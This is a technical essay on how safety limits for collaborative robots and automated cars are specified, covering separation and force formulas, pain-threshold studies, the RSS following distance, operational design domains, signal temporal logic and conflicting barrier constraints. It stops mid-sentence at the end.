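S_p = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

where v is the robot's speed, v_h the person's, T the reaction time, a the robot's deceleration, and C a single margin for uncertain perception. If S is the present separation, the speed limit is

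v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same limit in a method that replans a robot's path around people.

The middle column of the table shows the hospital robot's limit when a = 1.5 m/s², T = 0.2 s, v_h = 1.6 m/s and C = 0.5 m, the distance the robot must keep from people.

| Distance to the person | Speed limit from the formula | Speed limit from a straight ramp |
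|---|---|---|
| 0.82 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.14 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.77 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.29 m/s | 1.23 m/s |
| 3.47 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The last column shows a simpler rule for robot arms, from *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field, runs at full speed when the outer field is clear, and in between changes its speed in proportion to the distance. The exact speed limit is a curve that bends downwards, so a straight ramp between the same two end points stays below it. The ramp makes the robot somewhat slower than the limit allows, but it is safe if the end points are right. The method also records where people stand in the robot's workspace and uses these records to propose a better layout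 of the fields. The records help an integrator place the fields, but they do not justify a shorter protective distance, since someone may still walk in from an unusual direction.

Scanners cannot tell a person from a delivery cart, so the robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose dropping the term S_h when the approaching object is a machine, which cuts the required distance in their example from 2.92 m to 1.32 m. They treat the object as a person if a thermal camera measures more than 24 °C anywhere in its view. A camera with a narrow field of view could detect a person up to 4 m away, but a wide-angle camera's readings of a person 2.5 m or more away looked much like those of an empty room. The researchers point out that mistaking a warm cart for a person only slows the robot unnecessarily. Mistaking a person for a cart is dangerous, because the arm would keep moving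 at 2.5 m/s until the person was 1.32 m away, less than half the distance it needs.

### Power and force limiting

When a person and a robot work on the same part, keeping them metres apart is impractical. Power and force limiting instead derives a speed for the robot from the maximum force or pressure allowed on each region of the person's body.

Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the calculation. They replace the robot by a mass m_R and the part of the body it hits by a mass m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the skin and tissue. The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the spring holds the energy that has gone out of the motion:

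½ · m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v²

A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal and inserting the permitted force F_max gives the speed limit:

v_max = (F_max/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

If the limit is a pressure, the engineer multiplies it by the contact area to get the allowable force, so a narrow edge has to move more slowly than a broad pad.

Contact limits depend heavily on the type of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps a part of the body, for example a hand against a table. In *transient* contact, it strikes a part that is free to recoil. ISO/TS 15066 defines transient contact as lasting less than half a second and sets its limits at least twice as high as those for quasi-static contact. The example here uses round numbers that are not from the standard: a permitted clamping force of 150 N, a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, and masses of 4 kg for the robot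 and 1 kg for the hand.

| Situation | Permitted force | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief impact, hand free to move | 300 N | 1.5 m/s |
| Hand free to move, clamping limit applied | 150 N | 0.75 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table | 150 N | 0.34 m/s |

The trapped hand cannot move aside, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite. Doubling the robot's mass to 8 kg would reduce the limit in the middle row only slightly, to 0.71 m/s, while doubling the stiffness would reduce it to 0.53 m/s.

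An integrator who classifies a contact as transient may therefore run the robot more than four times as fast as one who classifies it as clamping. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, examines how engineers can interpret these definitions differently and reports measurements on four commercial robots to check whether the resulting forces stay within the limits. Zanella and colleagues add that a collision usually passes through both phases, with a brief impact followed by sustained pressure if the robot keeps pushing. The arm at 1.5 m/s could therefore satisfy the transient limit on first contact and break the clamping limit a moment later.

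### How researchers measured pain

ISO set the limits at the point where pain begins, so that contact should not cause even slight injuries. The best-known data come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person reported pain. Slow pressing resembles clamping, so the data do not show how much force people tolerate in an impact.

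In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary. They report that the Mainz experiments support only the pressure limits for clamping by a fairly narrow part of the robot. The limits for impacts and blunt contact are estimates from a literature they found limited, with few subjects and body regions.

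They therefore ran their own study with 112 people. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the body at 1 mm/s, and the subject released it with a hand switch as soon as the pressure became slightly painful. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the subject at speeds that rose by 0.05 m/s with each blow, or 0.01 m/s on the head, until the subject reported pain. One probe was a 14 mm aluminium square with rounded edges, and the other was a foam disc 30 mm across. Subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The study covered 28 places on the body instead of 29, because the physicians ruled out the neck muscle, where an impact could have affected important nerves.

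Pain thresholds differed between men and women in some regions of the body, so Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that calculates limits for a workforce of both. Their early tests on arms and legs also suggested that pain begins well below the force that causes injury, which supports using the onset of pain as a cautious limit, at least for the limbs.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that subjects began to feel pain at loads below the ISO/TS 15066 limits but could bear loads above them, and very few had even minor bruises afterwards. The comparison uses the third quartile of the measurements, which the paper describes as the representative value under ISO/TS 15066 too. At the pain-onset value, three quarters of the subjects have therefore already felt pain. A robot at the limit will thus hurt many of the people it touches, but on this evidence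 it will rarely injure them.

The doubling for brief impacts has some support. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a clinical trial of impacts on two places on the body, also reports a typical pain threshold for impacts about twice that for pinching. It notes that most earlier studies covered only pinching or clamping. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that real tissue is not a simple spring, since it stiffens as it deforms and absorbs energy, but they cite other work in which the spring model estimated peak force well.

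Measuring the finished installation can catch some of these errors, but it is expensive. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new requirements to lengthen commissioning and raise engineering costs, and suggest this may slow the spread of collaborative applications where collaboration is not strictly necessary. Integrators also have to choose the measuring points from experience, so they may miss the worst one.

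### A following distance for cars

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) any collision is dangerous, so a car's specification has to rely on distance. But it cannot guard against everything other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. The car cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and a rule against entering such situations would keep it off the road.

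*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a model meant to guarantee that the car never causes a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is never in one. It formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. One of its rules is not to hit the car in front, which sets a minimum gap between the two cars.

Suppose two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at b_front. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may still be accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b_rear. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the calculation runs as follows:

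- During the response, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ² = 20 + 1 = 21 m.
- It is now moving at v_r + aρ = 22 m/s and needs 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.

The gap must therefore be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, which is 2.8 seconds of driving. In general,

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_rear) − v_f²/(2b_front)

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both stand still, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

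The formula comes with a required reaction, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the *proper response*. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds and must then brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again. They prove by induction that a car always following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_front or reverses. For cars driving towards each other, the required distance is the sum of both stopping distances. With the values above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that is 163 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, states each rule as a theorem about two cars that follow the proper response.

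The assumed braking has a large effect on the gap:

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 81.7 m | 101.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 61.5 m | 81.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 41.3 m | 61.3 m |

A manufacturer can shorten the gap most by assuming that its own car brakes well. Halving the response time also shortens it, from 56.5 m to 40.4 m. But if the car follows at 56.5 m and worn tyres limit its braking to 3 m/s², less than assumed, it may need another 20 m to stop. In that worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at 11 m/s. If its brakes work as assumed but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it hits that car at 6.3 m/s.

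### Objections to the following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the objection that the rule makes cars too cautious. The harder the front car is assumed to brake, the fewer surprises remain, but in the extreme case the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. They propose that regulators set reasonable values, because these define what every driver may assume about everyone else. The values could differ for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars, which usually respond faster and brake more effectively than human drivers. This seems right, but the regulator then has to decide how many front cars may brake harder than the chosen value, and the model provides no basis for that decision.

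The formula also assumes that the gap and both speeds are known. If the front car is moving at 18 m/s but the rear car's sensors measure 20 m/s, the true minimum distance is 61.25 m and the computed distance is almost 5 m too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately from planning. They propose at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. They calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours through test driving alone would take around 30 billion miles, and that the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The 100,000-hour estimate is plausible only if the subsystems fail independently, which is hard to establish for sensors that observe the same scene under the same conditions, such as fog.

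A third difficulty is that the proof guarantees the car's correct behavior only when other drivers keep within the assumed limits. Finding out how often they exceed those limits requires observing real traffic, so the model reduces the need for driving data but does not remove it. All of these replies come from the company that proposed the model.

### Stating the assumptions: IEEE 2846

In April 2022, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider about other road users in a set of common driving situations. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

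The standard's assumptions are bounds, but it gives no numbers for them. When a car follows another vehicle, the developer assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. For a vehicle behind the car, the developer assumes bounds on its acceleration, weakest braking and response time. These four quantities also appear in the RSS formula. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the bounds include walking speed and response time.

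The overview names only two values that regulators had already set. The UN rules for automated lane keeping count any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules let a developer assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would give a gap of 61.5 m in the example above. For other quantities, developers have to rely on measurements, which vary widely. A literature review that accompanies the standard covers 30 documents, in which pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing without signals to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. A pedestrian 6 m from the car's path would reach it in four seconds at the lower speed and in about half a second at the higher one. A car that always allowed for the higher speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

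IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group behind IEEE 2846, states that the standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The group has since written a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, which includes ways to find and validate values for the bounds. Developers who follow IEEE 2846 have to take a position on each assumption, and outsiders can examine the numbers if the developer discloses them, but following the standard does not ensure that the numbers are right.

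### The operational design domain

Braking values that are correct on a dry road are wrong on ice. If both cars in the example could brake only half as hard, the minimum gap would be 92 m instead of 56.5 m. Manufacturers therefore also limit the surroundings in which a vehicle may drive itself. This limit, the *operational design domain*, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed the automated driving system. It works like any other admissible range, except that many of its entries are lists and most describe things the vehicle does not control.

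ISO 34503, a standard from 2023, provides a common way of writing such domains. It sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. A simple domain for an imaginary shuttle might look like this:

| Group | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped roads with separated directions of traffic | Level crossings, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility of at least 150 m, light rain | Snow, ice, standing water |
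| Dynamic elements | Own speed up to 20 m/s, cars and lorries | Pedestrians on the carriageway |

A table of permitted and excluded conditions also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't list, such as smoke from a roadside fire. Excluding all unlisted conditions makes the shuttle stop for smoke and for many harmless oddities, while permitting them lets it drive on into conditions that nobody considered. Separate limits can also permit unacceptable combinations, because they allow every quantity to be at its worst permitted value at once. For example, light rain, a visibility of 150 m and a speed of 20 m/s may each be acceptable on a road where all three together are not.

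A domain is useful only if the vehicle can detect when it is about to leave it. A map boundary is fairly easy to detect because the car tracks its position and can plan an exit in advance. Visibility is harder to judge because fog degrades the sensors that have to measure it. Friction is harder still because a car may detect a slippery road only when it brakes, which can be too late.

The boundary therefore needs a margin, just as "do not touch the wall" needed room to brake. With a response time of 1 s and braking of 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 70 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the domain allowed visibility down to 70 m, a shuttle at that speed could not stop within the distance it sees once the fog thickened. At 50 m of visibility, it would have to drive at 16.4 m/s or less. A limit of 150 m gives it time to recognise the fog and slow down, unless the fog begins abruptly, as it can in a valley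 or over a river. Leaving the domain triggers a recovery obligation, usually to reach a minimal risk condition. A company can also shrink the domain after deployment, as happened when robotaxis stopped using freeways.

### Fixed limits, limits that depend on state, and who sets them

Some limits are fixed, while others change with the machine's speed or its distance from people. One organisation chooses the rule for a limit, and another chooses the numbers that go into it.

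| Limit | Does it change with the situation? | Who sets the rule | Who supplies the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced robot speed of at most 250 mm/s | No | ISO | ISO |
| Protective separation distance | Yes, with speed | ISO | ISO for walking speed, the integrator for reaction and stopping |
| Force on a region of the body | Only with the type of contact | ISO | ISO, from pain studies and estimates |
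| Following distance under RSS | Yes, with both cars' speeds | Mobileye, as a proposal | The manufacturer, or a regulator where one has acted |
| Operational design domain | Usually not | The manufacturer, within what the law permits | The manufacturer |

A fixed limit is easy to check, but it has to suit the worst case. Integrators can calculate a fixed protective distance from the highest speeds of the robot and the person, but the robot then stops for people who are in no danger. Bricher and Müller report that integrators often hold a robot to the lowest speed that any part of the workspace requires. Their own system adjusted the speed to the nearest part of the body and finished a screwdriving task up to 15% faster than conventional safety technology, but it made a neural network part of the safety function. Unlike a fixed speed limit, a limit that depends on measured distance also needs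 a safe default in case the camera fails.

When organisations divide the work, they also have to pass on the numbers. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 robot standard requires the integrator's handbook to state stopping distances and response times, so a factory can check whether a new tool or a heavier load has made the protective distance too short. For cars, IEEE 2846 names the assumptions but leaves their values open. One manufacturer may assume that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and another may assume 10 m/s². Both will have considered the required assumption, but at 20 m/s their cars will follow at 56.5 m and 61.5 m respectively.

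## Rules that refer to time, written in temporal logic

An engineer can check a speed limit or a following distance at any single moment, but many road rules concern a stretch of time. A car that overtakes must return to its lane afterwards. A car behind a stopped school bus must wait until the bus closes its doors. Whether a car in the overtaking lane breaks the first rule depends on what it does next. Adding a timer to the car's state would turn the overtaking rule into an invariant ("no more than 10 s outside the lane"), but every such rule would need its own timer.

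Engineers write these rules in *temporal logic*. The older kind, *linear temporal logic* (LTL), works on sequences of true-or-false statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". *Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, works on measured quantities and adds explicit time limits. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a tutorial on both.

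### Always, eventually and until

The smallest unit of an STL formula is a *predicate*, a number computed from the state that counts as true when it is zero or positive. The hospital robot's separation rule gives the predicate d − 0.5 ≥ 0. Three operators then place predicates in time, here with limits in seconds:

| Operator | Meaning | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, G | True throughout the interval | The robot keeps 0.5 m from people for the next minute | G[0,60] (d ≥ 0.5) |
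| Eventually, F | True at some moment in the interval | The robot reaches its charger within ten minutes | F[0,600] (at charger) |
| Until, U | The first condition holds until the second becomes true, which happens within the interval | The car stays stopped until the bus closes its doors, within two minutes | stopped U[0,120] doors closed |

An operator without limits covers all future time, so an invariant is simply G with no interval. Operators can also contain one another. The overtaking rule becomes

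G (outside lane ⇒ F[0,10] inside lane)

A recovery obligation with a deadline has the form "whenever the car is outside its lane, it must be back inside within 10 s." The order of the operators G (always) and F (eventually) changes what a rule requires. GF kitchen requires a robot to return to the kitchen again and again, while FG kitchen requires it to eventually stay there.

The "until" in the bus formula requires the second condition to come true, so if the bus breaks down with its doors open, a car that keeps waiting violates the formula after two minutes. The rule needs a *weak until*, which is also satisfied if the first condition holds forever.

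### Robustness

*Robustness* measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, which a planner needs in order to choose between two imperfect routes. For a predicate, robustness is the predicate's own value. "Always" takes the lowest value in the interval, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative one means that it violates it, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states in a theorem.

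Suppose the hospital robot records its distance from a visitor once a second on two runs, and the rule is that this distance must always be at least 0.5 m.

| Time | First run | Margin | Second run | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.9 m | 0.4 | 0.9 m | 0.4 |
| 1 s | 0.6 m | 0.1 | 0.4 m | −0.1 |
| 2 s | 0.4 m | −0.1 | 0.4 m | −0.1 |
| 3 s | 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.4 m | −0.1 |
| Robustness | | −0.1 | | −0.1 |

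The first robot came too close in one reading and then backed off, while the second came too close and stayed there. Both have the same robustness because the minimum doesn't depend on how long a breach lasts. *Time robustness*, as *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) explains, measures how far the trajectory could shift earlier or later without changing the result, but it doesn't measure how close the robot came.

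Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, combine the two for a planner that ranks its rules. Let p(k) be the margin at step k, K the number of the last step, and τ the number of further steps for which the margin keeps its sign. Their measure at step k is

± max over τ of ( w·τ/K + |p(k + τ)| )

with the sign of p(k). "Always" then takes the minimum over all steps, as before. With w = 0.3, the first run still scores −0.1, since its breach covers only one reading. The second scores −(0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1) = −0.3.

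The weight w sets the trade-off between depth and duration. At w = 0.3, the second run is rated exactly as bad as a single reading of 0.2 m, and someone has to decide whether that is right for a heavy robot beside a patient.

Other measures average the violations instead of taking the minimum. Halder and colleagues object that averaging also mixes different rules together. If one rule is violated by 100 and another is barely satisfied, at 0.1, one such measure gives −50 for the pair, understating the violation by half. The standard minimum is also a problem for combined rules, because it compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. Halder and colleagues set the scale for each of their rules by hand and leave automatic scaling to future work.

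The tests used simulated traffic. In one scene, a car had to pass a broken-down vehicle, and standard robustness gave the same value to 11 of 21 candidate paths, although these returned to the lane in different ways. In another, an ambulance approached from behind. A planner using a pure time measure drove off the road and did not come back, while one using the combined measure moved aside and then returned to its lane. The combined measure took about twice as long to compute for a single rule but increased total planning time by only about 6%. Two of the averaging measures also distinguished the candidate paths, so the results support counting duration more strongly than they support this particular formula.

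### From the traffic code to a formula

Traffic law was not written for machines, and *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls its rules fuzzy and not well defined. The paper formalizes the law for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic (LTL) and evaluates the resulting rules on a public dataset. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) divides such work into analysing the logic of an article of law, writing the formula and choosing the thresholds.

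One of its examples is a Chinese regulation under which a red cross or red arrow prohibits vehicles in that lane from proceeding. In simplified form, the formula is

G (red light for own lane ⇒ not past the stop line)

Even this translation involves a choice, because it interprets "proceeding" as a position relative to a line. A car that was already past the line when the light changed violates this formula, though it has probably not broken the law. To avoid that, the formula would have to prohibit the act of crossing the line.

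The duty to keep a safe distance, which appears in the German traffic code, requires more decisions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work that translated it into temporal logic, together with restrictions on overtaking. Halder and colleagues use a version that reads, in simplified notation,

G (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in ⇒ distance ≥ safe distance)

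The formula still contains the term "safe distance", which a separate calculation, such as the RSS following distance, has to define. Whoever translates the rule must therefore also choose the braking values for that calculation.

The exception for cut-ins exists because another driver can make the gap too short in an instant. "Recent" means within the last ten time steps, or 2 s in the experiments. Suppose a car cuts in 30 m ahead, with both cars at 20 m/s. If the rear car brakes at 1 m/s² for 2 s, the gap grows to 32 m, but RSS with the earlier values still requires 44 m. At 2 m/s², the gap grows to 34 m and the requirement falls to 32.5 m. With a 2 s exception, the rear car must therefore brake noticeably after every close cut-in. A longer exception would allow gentler braking, but the car would spend more time too close.

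"As soon as possible" is harder still to translate, because no STL operator corresponds to it. Plain "eventually" allows a car to return to its lane an hour later, and no finite recording can prove a violation. A deadline of 10 s makes the rule checkable, but a return after 9.9 s then counts as full compliance and one after 10.1 s as a violation. The translator can also require the car to be in its lane at all times and use a measure that penalises each second outside it. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning, but the car then breaks the rule every time it overtakes.

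### Whether people can read the formulas

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read and check it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found that none of 25 papers claiming such readability had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based capture-the-flag game, each with an STL specification for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

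Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the worse error in a safety check. The English text did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

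The task was new to all participants, and it was harder than checking one recorded trajectory because they had to consider every plan that the formula allowed. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the figure predicts how well professionals would check a real robot, but a safety reviewer also has to consider every behaviour that a specification allows.

Training only partly helps people use temporal logic correctly. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports a multi-year study of how people translate between English and LTL. The participants included students on formal methods courses and researchers who already knew the logic. According to Siu and colleagues, participants translated formulas into English fairly well but made many errors translating English into formulas, and "eventually" and "until" were among the operators they misunderstood. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja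 and colleagues tried to improve how well people check specifications by using active learning, a standard teaching method.

*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a more favourable result. Readers were faster and more accurate when a long formula was split into levels. However, all of them had a scientific or technical background, and the analysis excluded those who scored poorly.

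Halder and colleagues reply that in practice experts write the formulas or derive them from data. Expertise helps, but specialists also make mistakes. The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues includes a formula for a robot that must avoid an epoxy floor. The formula ends with ¬G epoxy, which means "not always on the epoxy" and would let the robot spend all but a moment there. The correct version is G ¬epoxy, "never on the epoxy". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors, who have backgrounds in logic, needed a debugging tool that displays example trajectories to get their formulas right.

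When a formula is learned from data, people don't have to write it, but they still have to check it, which is the task Siu and colleagues tested. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) has the user accept or reject example behaviours instead of reading a formula. In its delivery example, the user accepts a run in which the robot picks up a parcel and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at once. The program discards every candidate formula inconsistent with these answers, then looks for a new example on which the remaining ones differ. This seems the most promising response to the difficulties found in the user studies, because people judge single behaviours instead of all possible ones. However, the method works with sequences of events, so it would not determine a safe distance in metres.

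### When the specification becomes the controller

In *reactive synthesis*, a program computes the controller directly from the specification, so an error in a formula carries over into the robot's behaviour. The result is either a controller that satisfies the specification in every modelled environment or a proof that none exists (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018, *Synthesis for Robots*). As with barrier functions, the guarantee applies only to the model.

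Maoz and Ringert (2018) report in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics* that student teams built about ten Lego robots this way and wrote more than 200 versions of their specifications. The paper's main example is a forklift from the same laboratory. Its specification began as five plain requirements, such as "do not run into obstacles", and grew into 12 guarantees about the robot and 9 assumptions about its surroundings.

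An early version of the forklift destroyed its lifting mechanism because the controller ordered a lift when the fork was already up. No formula in the specification forbade this. A programmer writing ordinary code would have known to avoid it, but the synthesis program worked only from the formulas.

Another requirement was that the forklift must never drop cargo at the station where it picked the cargo up. The forklift's sensor detects whether it is at a station but not which one, so the specification could not easily express this rule. The formula instead requires the forklift to leave the station between lifting and dropping. The forklift can therefore satisfy the formula but break the rule by driving out, turning round and dropping the cargo at the same station.

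A controller can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Maoz and Ringert considered assuming that the forklift would always eventually find another station, and that the station reading does not change while the forklift stands still. A controller has to keep its guarantees only if the assumptions hold. It could therefore stop the forklift between stations forever, so that the reading never changes, the first assumption is false, and the forklift no longer has to deliver anything. The synthesis program still reports success, and the fault appears only in testing or in use.

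Contradictory guarantees are easier to find. If one formula requires the forklift to drive forward whenever no obstacle is near and another requires it to stop when someone presses the emergency button, no controller can satisfy both when the button is pressed with no obstacle near. The synthesis program produces no controller, and other tools can find a smallest set of guarantees that cannot all be met.

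## How constraints come to conflict

A synthesis program can find the forklift's contradiction from the formulas alone. In most moving machines, whether two constraints are compatible also depends on speeds and distances, so design reviewers may miss a conflict that lasts half a second in one corridor. Some conflicts leave the machine with no permitted command, while others allow it only to stand still indefinitely.

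### Opposite commands

Suppose the hospital robot drives along a corridor with a person ahead and a heavy cart close behind. It must brake to keep its distance from the person and speed up to keep its distance from the cart. If u is its acceleration, the two barrier conditions might be

u ≤ −1 m/s² and u ≥ +0.5 m/s²

A robot that can brake and accelerate at 2 m/s² can satisfy either condition alone, but no value of u satisfies both. A stronger motor would not resolve this conflict, though it can help when a single invariant fails because the brakes are too weak.

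Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, prove that a common type of safe set for robot teams contains such states. The barrier function for each pair of robots counts on both of them to brake. Take three robots in a line that must stay 1 m apart and can each accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². The middle one is at rest, and the outer two approach it at 0.4 m/s. A pair needs 4 cm of spare distance if both robots respond, and 8 cm if only the outer one does. With 6 cm to spare, each pair looks safe. But the middle robot can move away from one neighbour only by moving towards the other, so two of the robots will come closer than 1 m whatever all three do. At the edge of the safe set, with a as the acceleration limit, the conditions are

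u_middle − u_left ≥ 2a and u_right − u_middle ≥ 2a

The first requires the middle robot to accelerate at +a and the second at −a.

Engineers can make a single invariant safer by assuming weaker brakes than the robot has, but this doesn't remove the conflict in a large team. If the invariants assume only a fraction θ of each robot's braking, a line of m robots still has states in which a breach is unavoidable whenever θ(m − 1) > 1. This condition holds for four or more robots if θ is 1/2, and for seven or more if θ is 1/5.

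### Looking too short a distance ahead

A planner can also steer into a conflict while obeying every rule within its view. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that starts to overtake a long truck and then meets a no-overtaking sign. Their version of the German rule is

G (no-overtaking sign ⇒ in rightmost lane)

and their planner looks 2 s ahead. Suppose the car drives at 25 m/s and the truck, which is 18 m long, at 20 m/s. The car pulls out 10 m behind the truck, with the sign 150 m ahead. To pass the truck and return to the lane 10 m in front of it, a car 4.5 m long needs 8.5 s and about 212 m. The sign comes within the planner's 2 s only after 4 s, when it is 50 m away and the car is beside the truck. The car can no longer get past in time. To drop 10 m behind the truck before the sign, it would have to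 brake at about 6.1 m/s², which counts as an emergency manoeuvre under the UN lane-keeping rules. Had the planner responded to the sign from 100 m away, steady braking at about 2.5 m/s² would have been enough.

Huang and colleagues keep the short planning horizon and add an estimate of what lies beyond it. They train a neural network to predict a value V for each state,

V = expected sum of 0.99ᵏ · rₖ over future steps k

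where the reward r combines the robustness of a traffic rule with progress towards the destination. The planner then prefers trajectories with a high V. They trained and tested it on recorded German motorway traffic, into which they had inserted the signs by hand. With the sign at 300 m, the planner without the network began to avoid the left lane 50 m before it, and the network's values began to fall about 70 m before it. At 25 m/s the extra 20 m is less than a second of warning, far short of what the car beside the truck needs. Some of this gain may also come from better information, since the network received the sign's position from up to 100 m away. The paper supports its claim with maps of V and training curves and doesn't count how many breaches the method prevented.

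### Rules without their exceptions

A car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle on a road with a solid centre line. Its specification forbids crossing the line and requires 1 m of clearance from obstacles. The car can obey both rules by stopping, so a program that searches for contradictions finds none, but the car never reaches its destination and blocks the road. A human driver would cross the line once the other side was clear. The specification has to permit this explicitly:

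G (crossing solid line ⇒ own lane blocked ∧ oncoming lane clear)

The author then has to define "blocked", because a queue at a traffic light also blocks the lane. Adding a progress requirement, such as "pass any obstacle within two minutes", helps to find missing exceptions because it turns the endless wait into a contradiction that a program can detect.

The no-overtaking rule of Huang and colleagues has a similar gap. If a vehicle breaks down in the right lane beyond the sign, a car that follows the formula must wait behind it. An exception can also be too wide. Another of their rules forbids driving faster than traffic in a lane to the left, unless that traffic is queuing or congested and the car is only slightly faster. Their simplified formula omits the "only slightly faster" condition, so a car could pass a stationary queue at 30 m/s and still comply.

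### Robots that wait for each other

If four robots reach a crossing at the same moment and each must give way to the robot on its right, all four wait and none ever moves. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) defines a *deadlock* as a state in which every robot's speed and commanded acceleration are zero and no robot has cleared the crossing. All distance constraints can hold in this state, so a safety filter has nothing to correct.

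### Testing for compatibility before deployment

Barrier conditions are usually linear in the command, so engineers can write each one as cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where c and d depend on the current state. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints *compatible* if one command satisfies them all. Their test is that, for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0,

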